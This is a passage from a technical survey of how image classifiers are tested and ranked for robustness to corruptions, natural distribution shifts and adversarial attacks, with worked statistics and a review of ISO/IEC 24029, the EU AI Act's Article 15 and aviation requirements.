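This procedure is overconfident when classifiers are truly tied. One of them will lead in the original data by luck, and the lead carries over because every resample comes from those data. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, correct for this by drawing fewer items in each resample than the original test contained. Smaller resamples vary more, so a lead due to luck no longer dominates them. However, classifiers with small but real differences also look more interchangeable than they are. No method for choosing the resample size is generally accepted, though Xu and colleagues report that their results change little with it.

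Xu and colleagues' main example is a leaderboard of language models, but their method works for any table of passes and failures. SWE-bench Verified had results for 173 models on 500 programming tasks, and two models tied for first with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues drew sets of 268 tasks 5,000 times. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed model came first in 26.4%. Both leaders had 80% rank intervals of 1 to 6.

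Xu and colleagues then group the models into tiers. Going down the leaderboard, they add a model to the current tier as long as the rank intervals of all its members share at least one rank. The top tier on SWE-bench Verified had 13 models. Tiers reflect the uncertainty in the ranking better than 173 separate places do, but their boundaries are partly arbitrary. If three models have rank intervals of 1–3, 2–4 and 4–5, the first two form a tier and the third starts a new one, even though the second and third could both be fourth.

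The top-ranked classifier's measured failure rate is also likely to be lower than its true rate, an effect known as the winner's curse. Suppose ten classifiers all have a true failure rate of 10%, and a tester runs each on its own set of 1,000 images. The standard error is about 0.95 percentage points, so the lowest of the ten measured rates will be around 8.5% on average, even though that classifier's true rate is still 10%. Testing all ten on the same images reduces the effect but rarely removes it.

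On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues estimate that luck inflated the leaders' score by 0.9 points. Of the 13 increases in the record score in 2025, 7 were smaller than that. They tested their correction for this inflation on 14 benchmarks by ranking the models on half the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and 0.73 after it. A tester with enough images can avoid needing the correction by choosing the winner on one half of the seed images and publishing its failure rate on the other half.

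Resampling images leaves the list of corruptions fixed. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) instead treats the tasks in a benchmark as a sample and predicts a model's rank on a new one. It first calculates a rank interval for each task, then combines them into a wider interval. If the error allowance is 5% at each of the two stages, the final interval should contain the model's rank on a new task at least 90% of the time. Treating each corruption in a suite as a task would give the range of ranks a classifier might take on an untested corruption. The guarantee requires the new corruption to come from the same distribution as the old ones, but the designers of ImageNet-C chose their 15 corruptions by judgement, not at random.

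## Whether a ranking holds for other images and other suites

A ranking that stays the same under resampling can still change when a buyer's photographs differ from the test images and are corrupted in different ways. To check whether the best classifier on one suite is also the best on another, a tester can run the same classifiers on both and compare the rankings.

### Measuring how well two rankings agree

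Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, provide a real example. They trained the same type of network, ResNet-50, with several kinds of data augmentation, which means adding altered images to the training data. They then measured its error on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-C-bar, their own suite of ten other corruptions. Ordinary training and four of the methods gave these results:

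| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Rank | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 49.2% | 1 | 52.4% | 1 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 2 | 56.6% | 4 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 3 | 55.8% | 3 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 4 | 55.7% | 2 |
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 5 | 57.7% | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference d between each classifier's two ranks. With n classifiers,

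ρ_S = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Two classifiers each moved two places, so the sum is 4 + 4 = 8 and the correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

Kendall's tau instead compares classifiers in pairs. The five classifiers make ten pairs, and the two suites rank seven in the same order and three in opposite orders, so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Tau is easier to interpret because the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau)/2, or 70% here.

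Five classifiers are too few for a firm conclusion. Two random orders would have a tau of 0.4 or more about 24% of the time. AugMix also leads Patch Gaussian by only 0.1 points on ImageNet-C, and each figure varies by about half a point between training runs. If the two methods swapped places, Spearman's correlation would fall from 0.6 to 0.3.

A high correlation between suites can mislead a buyer even when it is calculated over many classifiers. Adding a few very weak classifiers raises the correlation, because they come last on every suite. The buyer is usually choosing among the top few, so the tester should also calculate the agreement for those alone.

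### Corruptions and attacks

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, tested whether training a network against common image damage also protects it against adversarial attacks, and vice versa. They trained ResNet-18 networks to recognise birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs of each. Their suite had ten perturbations: Gaussian noise, blur, electrical interference, blocked-out areas, shifts, rotations, upside-down images, and changes in contrast, brightness and colour. They left out JPEG compression because it barely affected the normally trained network.

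Their robustness score is accuracy on the altered images divided by clean accuracy, so 1 means no loss. They used four attacks, including PGD, the step-by-step gradient search. The attacks in this table had full access to the network:

| Training | Mean of ten perturbations | Gaussian noise | Blur | Contrast | Brightness | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
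| On all ten perturbations | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| On PGD attacks | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.42 |

Training on the perturbations gave almost no protection against PGD attacks, and training on PGD examples left the mean unchanged at 0.85. Laugros and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent. Three other adversarially trained networks had means of 0.84 or 0.85.

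The mean stayed the same because adversarial training made the network much better under noise and blur but worse under changes in contrast and brightness. The conclusion therefore depends on the mix of perturbations. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur among its 15 corruptions. Counting the noise score three times and the blur score four times would give the PGD-trained network a mean of 0.88 and the ordinary one 0.83, and adversarial training would seem to help.

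This may explain part of a disagreement in the literature. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found that adversarial training improved the overall score on a corruption suite, especially through the blurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that a defence against attacks made predictions more stable under ordinary image changes. Some link between resistance to attacks and resistance to noise is expected mathematically. If random noise around an image causes failures at a given rate, the nearest failure must lie within a certain distance, so training that pushes failures beyond that distance must lower the failure rate in noise. The argument does not extend to fog or low contrast.

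Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got a different result on the full ImageNet. Their adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one under elastic distortion and JPEG compression, and far less accurate under some other corruptions. A network they trained with noise did well on ImageNet-C and resisted attacks slightly better than the ordinary one. They point out that the 2019 noise study did not test adversarially trained networks on ImageNet.

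Later work supports keeping scores for corruption and attacks separate. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) progressively narrowed one internal layer of a network. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, and clean accuracy fell too, while robustness to attacks was low at every width. Ranking such networks by corruption accuracy would therefore show almost nothing about their robustness to attacks.

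A ranking can also change with the type of score. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), the network ZACH-ViT had the best mean rank on clean images, on corrupted images and under a single-step attack, and the second best under PGD. Another model, ABMIL, had lower clean performance on most of the image sets but kept a larger share of it under corruptions (96% against 92%) and under PGD (30% against 18%).

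*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that describe images in words. It found that models with two adversarially trained image encoders, the parts that process the picture, handled common corruptions better than earlier robust models at every severity. The comparison is between robust models, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training works better than ordinary training on corruptions.

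### Artificial damage and new photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared artificial changes with natural ones on a much larger scale, testing 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 settings. The settings included 38 corruptions, several attacks and seven sets of unaltered images. Of these seven sets, ImageNetV2 contains new photographs gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and others consist of video frames.

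More accurate classifiers tend to do better on any test set, so Taori and colleagues separate robustness from general accuracy. They define effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the new one, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy that ordinary classifiers with the same acc₁ typically reach on the new set. To find β, they convert each accuracy a to ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and fit a straight line through 78 ordinary classifiers.

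Suppose classifier A's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard images to 75% on the new ones, and classifier B's falls from 90% to 76%. If ordinary classifiers with 80% and 90% accuracy on the standard images typically get 68% and 79% on the new ones, A has an effective robustness of +7 points and B of −3. A researcher would want to study how A was made, but a buyer should choose B because it labels slightly more of the new images correctly.

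A training method can have positive effective robustness and still make a classifier less accurate on the new images. Suppose it lowers accuracy from 80% to 70% on the standard images and from 68% to 62% on the new ones. If the trend at 70% standard accuracy is 57% on the new images, the classifier is now 5 points above the trend but 6 points less accurate on the new images than before. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy on the new images relative robustness, and argue that a useful method needs both effective and relative robustness to be positive.

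For ordinary classifiers, accuracy on the standard test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit) and on ObjectNet nearly as well (0.95). A ranking by clean accuracy therefore holds for new photographs. Most training methods meant to improve robustness added little or nothing to the accuracy that this trend predicts.

Training on much more data was the main exception, but the gains were small and uneven. On the four sets of new photographs and single video frames, some of the best classifiers trained this way were one or two points above the trend, but one network trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below it.

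Taori and colleagues then checked whether classifiers with extra robustness to artificial changes also had extra robustness to natural ones. The table gives the Pearson correlation, which uses the sizes of the scores instead of their ranks:

| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
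| Video frames, ImageNet classes | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Video frames, YouTube | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A corruption score thus predicts extra robustness poorly on new photographs and moderately well on video frames, perhaps because video frames more often contain the motion blur and compression that corruption suites imitate. The photographs in ImageNetV2 are not damaged, so the weak correlation there doesn't show that artificial fog fails to predict performance in real fog.

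Adversarially trained networks showed a benefit on video when the test scored only the worst frame among near-identical neighbours. On one such set they were 6.7 points above the trend on average. But the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so the ordinary network was still the better choice.

Some corruptions are better than others for predicting robustness to natural changes. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) assembled smaller suites from selected corruptions. On average, their scores correlated much better than ImageNet-C's with robustness to drawings, artworks and especially difficult photographs, but worse with robustness on ImageNetV2. Selecting corruptions that better predict robustness to some natural changes seems to make a suite worse at predicting robustness to others.

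### Corruptions unlike the training images

Mintun and colleagues tested how much a network gains from training on images that resemble a test corruption but don't contain it. Overlaying slightly shifted copies of an image makes it look blurred, and networks trained on such images did much better on motion-blurred ones. Training on images with colour changes didn't help.

Similarity between an augmentation and a corruption is measured using the last internal layer of a network, which turns each image into a list of numbers. Each alteration is represented by the average change it makes to these numbers over 100 images. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is the distance from the corruption to the most similar of 100,000 random samples of the augmentation. On small photographs, this distance predicted the error well. Its Spearman correlation with the error was above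 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions, across 512 combinations of augmentations.

Mintun and colleagues then built ImageNet-C-bar to be unlike ImageNet-C. They made 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and sparkles, and selected the ten most distant from those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network with ordinary training had about the same error on both suites.

Every augmentation method did worse on the new suite, ImageNet-C-bar, than on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, reduced the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.1 on ImageNet-C-bar. AugMix, which mixes several image changes, kept more of its gain, reducing the error by 8.9 and 5.3 points. The strongest method, DeepAugment combined with AugMix, reduced it by 17.1 and 9.4 points. Five robust networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed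 no consistent decline, so the new suite isn't simply harder.

The new suite's ranking also depends on which corruptions it includes. If the suite had left out two of its ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, practically the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. AugMix would still have had the lowest error, at 54.3%. A tester can check any suite by removing one or two corruptions at a time and seeing how the ranking changes.

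### When the training data already contain the damage

When ImageNet-C was designed, it was safe to assume that most classifiers had learned from the fairly clean photographs in ImageNet. Many newer classifiers learn from collections such as LAION, which holds hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures from the web. These collections include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed images. This is a form of contamination even if the training data don't contain the test images themselves, because the kinds of damage in the suite are meant to be unfamiliar to the classifier.

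Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. They also used a standard statistical measure of the distance between sets of images, where lower means more similar. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their new suite. Neither finding shows how much familiarity with the corruptions raised any classifier's score.

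There is also evidence against a large effect. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that classifiers trained on more data did only moderately better on ImageNet-C but much better on artworks and other unusual depictions. The paper's explanation, that standard training sets typically lack noise, blur and weather effects, contradicts the premise of LAION-C. A direct test would be to train the same network on web data with and without the corrupted images.

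Whether contamination matters depends on how the ranking is used. A buyer whose cameras operate in fog need not care that a classifier was trained on foggy images from the web. Contamination is a problem when someone uses the score to predict performance under untested kinds of image damage.

LAION-C tries to restore unfamiliarity with six highly artificial distortions, each at five strengths:

- Mosaic replaces tiles of the image with other pictures of similar colour.
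- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and separates its colours.
- Vertical lines redraws the image with short line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers scatters small pieces of other photographs over it.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares lighter and darker.

The suite has 131,040 images in 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. Nineteen people each saw 600 images for 2.5 seconds apiece and chose a class. The table compares their accuracy, in per cent, with that of some of the models:

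| | Mosaic | Lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| BEiT-v2-L | 52.4 | 44.8 | 63.2 | 70.2 | 11.8 | 43.8 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
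| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

The best classifiers beat the best person on average, mainly because they did better on the last three distortions. At full strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, so Li and colleagues think the classifiers probably recognise the background. Using the background is a real ability, but it could fail when an object appears in an unusual place. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that answers questions about images, nearly matched the best person.

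Li and colleagues ranked 40 classifiers on LAION-C and ImageNet-C and found a Kendall's tau of 0.66 between the two rankings. The rankings therefore put about 83% of the 780 pairs of classifiers in the same order and roughly 130 pairs in the opposite order. Some of this disagreement may come from the number of classes, which was 1,000 for ImageNet-C and 16 for LAION-C. They also included only classifiers with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, and leaving out weak classifiers usually lowers a rank correlation.

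LAION-C has its own weakness as a guide to choosing a classifier. Its distortions include mosaics of unrelated photographs, which cameras rarely produce, so a high score is evidence of flexibility rather than of good performance under any likely damage. Further training can also quickly make the distortions familiar to a classifier. When Li and colleagues trained one classifier further on the six distortions, its accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%. They ask developers not to train on the suite except for analysis.

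### The same damage with different questions

Changing the images and the task can reorder models even when the alterations stay the same. Saxena and colleagues applied the same 133 alterations to two question sets for vision-language models, MMBench and the exam-style MMMU-Pro. When nine models are ranked on each set by average accuracy on altered images (clean accuracy minus average loss), the two rankings barely agree, with a Kendall's tau of only about 0.1.

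Much of the difference between the models' rankings on MMBench and MMMU-Pro reflects knowledge and reasoning, since MMMU-Pro is hard even with perfect images. Ranking the models by mRCE, the average loss relative to the benefit of seeing the image, gives a Kendall's tau of 0.5 between the two benchmarks, and Qwen3-VL-30B still falls from first on MMBench to seventh on MMMU-Pro. A buyer who wants a model to read damaged X-rays therefore needs a ranking based on X-rays, even if a general suite includes the right kinds of damage.

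### Fresh tests and combined tests

One remedy is a hidden test set. The organisers keep the images and corruption settings secret, and developers submit their classifiers for testing. This makes it harder to train for the test, though developers who submit many versions can still learn from the scores. Outsiders have to trust the organisers to label the images correctly, because they can't check the labels themselves.

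Organisers can also replace the test material regularly. The results for ImageNetV2 suggest that replacing only the photographs would lower scores without changing the order of ordinary classifiers much. Replacing the corruptions matters more, as ImageNet-C-bar shows. The organisers should not choose new images by collecting the failures of one current classifier, because such a set exaggerates some differences between classifiers and hides others. ImageNet-A, another of Taori and colleagues' test sets, consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to random guessing on it, while better ones improved by at least 8 points for each extra point of ordinary accuracy.

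Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back some corruptions from development, just as developers hold back photographs. The held-back corruptions have to be unlike those used in development. They consider ImageNet-C's four extra development corruptions unsuitable because these look too much like the 15 in the test. Laugros and colleagues found that networks trained on nine of their ten perturbations were slightly more robust to the tenth than an ordinary network was.

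Testers can also report several suites together, as long as the suites measure different things. Laugros and colleagues found that training on speckle noise raised the score under salt-and-pepper noise from 0.79 to 0.96, so a suite that includes both types of noise partly counts the same ability twice. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) recommends avoiding corruptions whose robustness scores are closely correlated.

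*A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) combines five types of test data: clean images, corrupted images, images altered by AutoAttack, objects from unknown classes, and meaningless patterns such as scrambled pixels. The classifier may reject an image if its confidence is below a threshold, which the tester sets so that the classifier accepts 95% of the clean images it labels correctly. The detection accuracy rate (DAR) is the share of images that the classifier either accepts with the right label or rejects when it would have got the label wrong.

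Suppose a classifier receives 100 foggy photographs:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Label would be right | 60 | 10 |
| Label would be wrong | 12 | 18 |

Its DAR is 60 + 18 = 78%, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 70%. For unknown objects and meaningless patterns, only rejection counts as correct. The final score is the average over the five types, so adding more sets of unknown objects doesn't give that type more weight.

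Spratling found that networks almost always did worst on either the attacked images or the meaningless patterns, which most corruption suites leave out. As usual with a single average, the weights are arbitrary. DAR can also reward a classifier that is useless in a given condition. For example, a classifier that would mislabel 90 of 100 foggy photographs scores 90% if it rejects all 100. That may be acceptable if a person examines the rejected images, but a driverless car still has to identify what is in front of it. The five separate scores, with the share of rejected images beside each, would be more useful to a buyer.

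### Why a fixed public suite is still needed

None of these remedies replaces a fixed public suite. If the images change every year, a fall in the best failure rate from 40% to 35% could mean better classifiers or an easier test. With a fixed suite, a tester can compare a new classifier with published results from 2019 without rerunning the old classifiers. Because the suite is public, anyone can also repeat the test and check it for mistakes, as researchers did with the severity scales of ImageNet-C.

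Organisers can keep scores on a hidden suite partly comparable across versions by running the same few old classifiers on each one. Those classifiers do not change, so any change in their scores must come from the test. The organisers can then adjust other classifiers' scores for that change, but only approximately, because a new version may be harder for one type of classifier than another.

The two kinds of suite work best together. A tester can publish each classifier's failure rate on the fixed public suite next to its rate on a recent hidden one, with an old, ordinarily trained classifier as a reference. In Mintun and colleagues' results, the ordinarily trained classifier had almost the same error on both suites, while the one trained with Patch Gaussian had an error 7.3 points higher on the unfamiliar suite. A buyer can see from such a gap that much of the classifier's advantage on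 the public suite may not extend to other damage.

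## What technical standards and laws require

No international standard or EU law requires a particular test suite, such as ImageNet-C or RobustBench. The official documents, several of which are still drafts, mostly cover how to plan, justify and record a robustness test. The tester chooses the images, how to alter them and the pass mark.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO and IEC, the main international bodies for technical standards, have a series titled *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Part 1 (2021) is a technical report that surveys existing methods and sets no requirements. Part 2 (2023) is a full standard on formal methods. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, and its 2026 notice gives 27 March 2026 as the closing date for comments.

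Part 1 divides the methods into three groups:

| Methods | Question | Examples | Detailed guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | How far does measured performance fall when conditions change? | Corruption suites, random sampling | Part 3 (draft) |
| Formal | Does a property provably hold for every input in a region? | Verifiers | Part 2 |
| Empirical | Is the observed behaviour satisfactory in realistic use? | Field trials, expert judgement | Part 1 only |

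The groups overlap. Part 1 lists benchmarking as an empirical method, but a fixed public test suite gives reproducible figures, which Part 1 describes as a feature of statistical methods. Under Part 1, testers are expected to combine methods from different groups.

Part 1 defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". No classifier can do that, so the tester has to narrow the definition. Part 1 sets out six steps: state the goals and metrics, plan the tests in a written protocol, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide whether the system met the goals. If it didn't, the tester returns to an earlier step and may change the metrics. Changing them is sensible during development, but a pass is weak evidence of robustness if the tester kept changing the metric until the classifier passed.

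Part 2 allows testers to compare networks on a stability criterion, which states where the output must stay the same, only if the networks perform the same task and the criterion covers the same set of inputs and proves the same objective. Testers therefore can't rank two classifiers by comparing a proof at a radius of 2/255 for one with a proof at 8/255 for the other.

None of the three parts specifies a set of test images, a list of perturbations or a pass mark. Part 1 describes robustness evaluation as case-specific, and the draft of Part 3 states that it is impossible to list every circumstance to test because the circumstances depend on the use.

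### What the draft of Part 3 asks for

In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Under the ISO/IEC draft, the tester shall define and document the conditions in which people will use the system. The tester shall also set and justify a threshold before the assessment, test each perturbation separately where possible, and test meaningful combinations of perturbations. The draft covers two of the methods described in earlier sections, Webb and colleagues' multi-level splitting and Tit and colleagues' faster test.

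The draft has two main pass rules. Under one, a system is robust if its failure rate on a test is below the threshold. Under the other, it is robust if its performance drops by less than the threshold when conditions get worse. The two rules can give opposite results:

| | Accuracy on clear images | Accuracy in fog | Drop | Failure rate in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95% | 88% | 7 points | 12% |
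| Classifier B | 70% | 66% | 4 points | 34% |

B passes and A fails if the rule is a maximum drop of 5 points, but the results are reversed if the rule is a maximum failure rate of 15%. A buyer who reads only that a classifier "met the standard" would need to ask which rule the tester used.

The failure-rate rule also ignores sampling error, because it compares the measured rate directly with the threshold. With a 1% threshold and 1,000 independent tests, a classifier passes if it fails at most nine. A classifier with a true failure rate of 1.2% would pass about 24% of the time. A stricter tester could require the upper 95% confidence limit to be below 1%, which allows at most four failures.

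Developers have some room to choose a convenient threshold. If they set none at the start, the draft lets them set one during development in light of a baseline measurement. A developer who finds that a classifier fails on 8% of foggy images could allow a failure rate of up to 9%. The draft requires a written justification, but this guards against convenient thresholds only if someone reads it critically.

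The draft gives especially little detail on adversarial attacks. It suggests measuring the error rate under a fixed maximum perturbation and names methods such as PGD and the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which takes a single gradient step. It doesn't specify a perturbation radius, number of steps or minimum attack strength. Many published networks seemed more robust than they were because they were tested with weak attacks, so a developer could follow this advice and still report a badly inflated score.

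The draft extends testing beyond the single run that a leaderboard usually records. If developers move a network to hardware with lower numerical precision, they should check that it still meets its thresholds. Once the system is in use, its operators shall regularly collect representative data and test it again, more often where the risks are higher.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, such as deciding on promotions at work, and systems built into certain regulated products. Many image classifiers fall into neither group.

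Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces in full, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. It gives no figure for "appropriate". Its other paragraphs deal separately with several problems that robustness researchers often group together:

- Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it.
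- Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers may achieve robustness through backup systems as well as through a better classifier.
- Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity. Its measures include, where appropriate, protection against adversarial examples.

Fog and sensor noise seem to fall mainly under paragraph 4, and deliberate attacks under paragraph 5. This division fits the evidence that a classifier can be robust to one and not the other.

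Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies", working with organisations such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. It doesn't oblige developers to run any benchmark. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the difficulties of applying these provisions and aims to close the gap between the law's terms and those of machine learning research.

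The EU has delayed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, partly to give companies access to the necessary standards before the requirements take effect. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026.

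### The missing European standard

The EU leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that products that follow it meet the corresponding legal requirements. A harmonised robustness standard would therefore matter far more to most developers than the short text of Article 15.

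The European standard on robustness is at an early stage. CEN and CENELEC first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in a document numbered prEN 18229-2. In December 2025, Spain's AI agency still described that document as the future foundation for assessing both (AESIA, 2025). The plan has since changed. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards body, lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as a separate Part 5, both with a start date of 4 August 2026, about 16 months before the first legal deadline.

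Among the other standards, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the one on quality management, EN 18286, as published and those on risk management, datasets and cybersecurity as still in development. CEN and CENELEC had already agreed in October 2025 to speed up the work, a measure that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these standards are developed.

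The closest draft for image classifiers is CEN's *Artificial Intelligence - Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (2026). It defines metrics and requires their calculation to be fully reproducible, but warns that these metrics alone don't guarantee stable performance in all conditions. For robustness, it refers readers to prEN 18229-2, a number now assigned to the planned transparency standard.

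Even a finished robustness standard may not settle how to test a classifier. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a tester has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable, under which perturbations and in which environment. It finds that the planned standards are meant to cover all kinds of AI and don't yet offer the range of technical options that the Commission requested. It proposes several layers of standards, with general rules above more specific ones.

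National guides fill some of the gap, but they aren't binding, and small differences in wording can change the test. In ISO/IEC's Part 2, an example photograph of a car must keep its label under every rotation within 5 degrees. AESIA's version requires the label to stay the same after a rotation of 5 degrees. Read literally, AESIA's version takes two test images, one for each direction, while the original also covers every angle in between. The change was probably unintended, but a developer could pass AESIA's test and fail ISO/IEC's.

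### Operating conditions in aviation

The AI Act leaves aircraft mainly to aviation safety law, where engineers start from written requirements. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, already includes robustness tests with abnormal inputs, much like Ballista's. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that learned software is harder to certify because data rather than written instructions determine what it does. The non-binding paper, written by a group that includes engineers from Airbus, Thales and Safran, lists "specifiability" as a separate challenge from robustness, since engineers can't test a requirement they can't write down.

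One approach is to describe the operating conditions in measurable terms. For a face detector, ISO/IEC's Part 2 uses attributes such as a face that is at least 40 pixels wide and high and more than 70% visible. The draft of Part 3 divides a self-driving vehicle's operating conditions into weather, lighting and road, then derives the perturbations from them.

Suppose pilots use a classifier to check whether a runway is in view. The goal "robust to haze" might become a requirement to fail on fewer than 1% of daylight images taken 1 to 3 kilometres from the runway, with visibility of at least 5 kilometres. Meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast. A visibility of 5 kilometres therefore corresponds to a density β of about 3/5,000, or 0.0006 per metre, in the haze formula from the section on image changes. At 3 kilometres the runway then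 keeps e^(−1.8), or about 17%, of its contrast, so the tests need to cover remaining contrast from 17% to nearly 100%.

ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, which resembles a flat haze, keeps between 40% and 5% of the original contrast. Its two strongest settings are outside the requirement, and the suite has no setting above 40%, the milder range in which most flights would probably take place.

A requirement also differs from a leaderboard in how it treats a weak spot. The draft of Part 3 requires the tester to check each part of the operating conditions against its own threshold. With invented figures for the runway classifier, the results might be:

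| Condition | Failure rate must be below | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Haze | 1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Low sun | 1% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Average | no limit | 0.6% | 0.7% |

Classifier A would rank first on a leaderboard that uses the average, but only B meets the requirement. To show with 95% confidence that B's failure rate in low sun is below 1%, the tester would need about 24,000 independent images if the measured rate stayed at 0.9%. A leaderboard can compare many classifiers with less testing because it doesn't have to show that any of them is good enough for a particular aircraft.

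### What to report

To make a test comparable, testers need to record enough detail for someone else to repeat it. The example entries are for the small blur-and-fog suite from the first section, and the results are invented. In the last column, "research practice" marks items that the ISO/IEC documents don't require but that other researchers would need in order to check or compare the result.

| Item | Example entry | Status |
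|---|---|---|
| Seed images | 1,000 labelled daylight photographs from 400 sites, with the selection rules | Required by the draft of Part 3 |
| Perturbations | Blur and fog at three severities each, with all parameter values | Draft requires the types and recommends describing their intensity |
| Input model | Every effect and severity equally likely | Draft requires representative data; stating the weights is research practice |
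| Oracle | The label matches the seed image's label; people checked the recorded failures | Draft requires the expected behaviour where the method needs it; the human check is research practice |
| Scoring rule and pass mark | Mean of the failure rates for blur and fog; below 6%, set in advance | Required by the draft |
| Software | Versions of the classifier, suite and image library; random seeds | Draft requires a description of the tools; versions and seeds are research practice |
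| Independent seed images | 400 sites, counting photographs from one site as related | Research practice |
| Confidence interval | 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 4.1% to 5.9% from resampling sites | Research practice |
| Overlap with training data | No shared photographs; training included blur but not fog | Draft recommends independent test data; reporting overlap is research practice |

Article 15 doesn't name any of these items. The ISO/IEC requirements are voluntary unless a contract or law refers to them, and those in Part 3 may change before publication.

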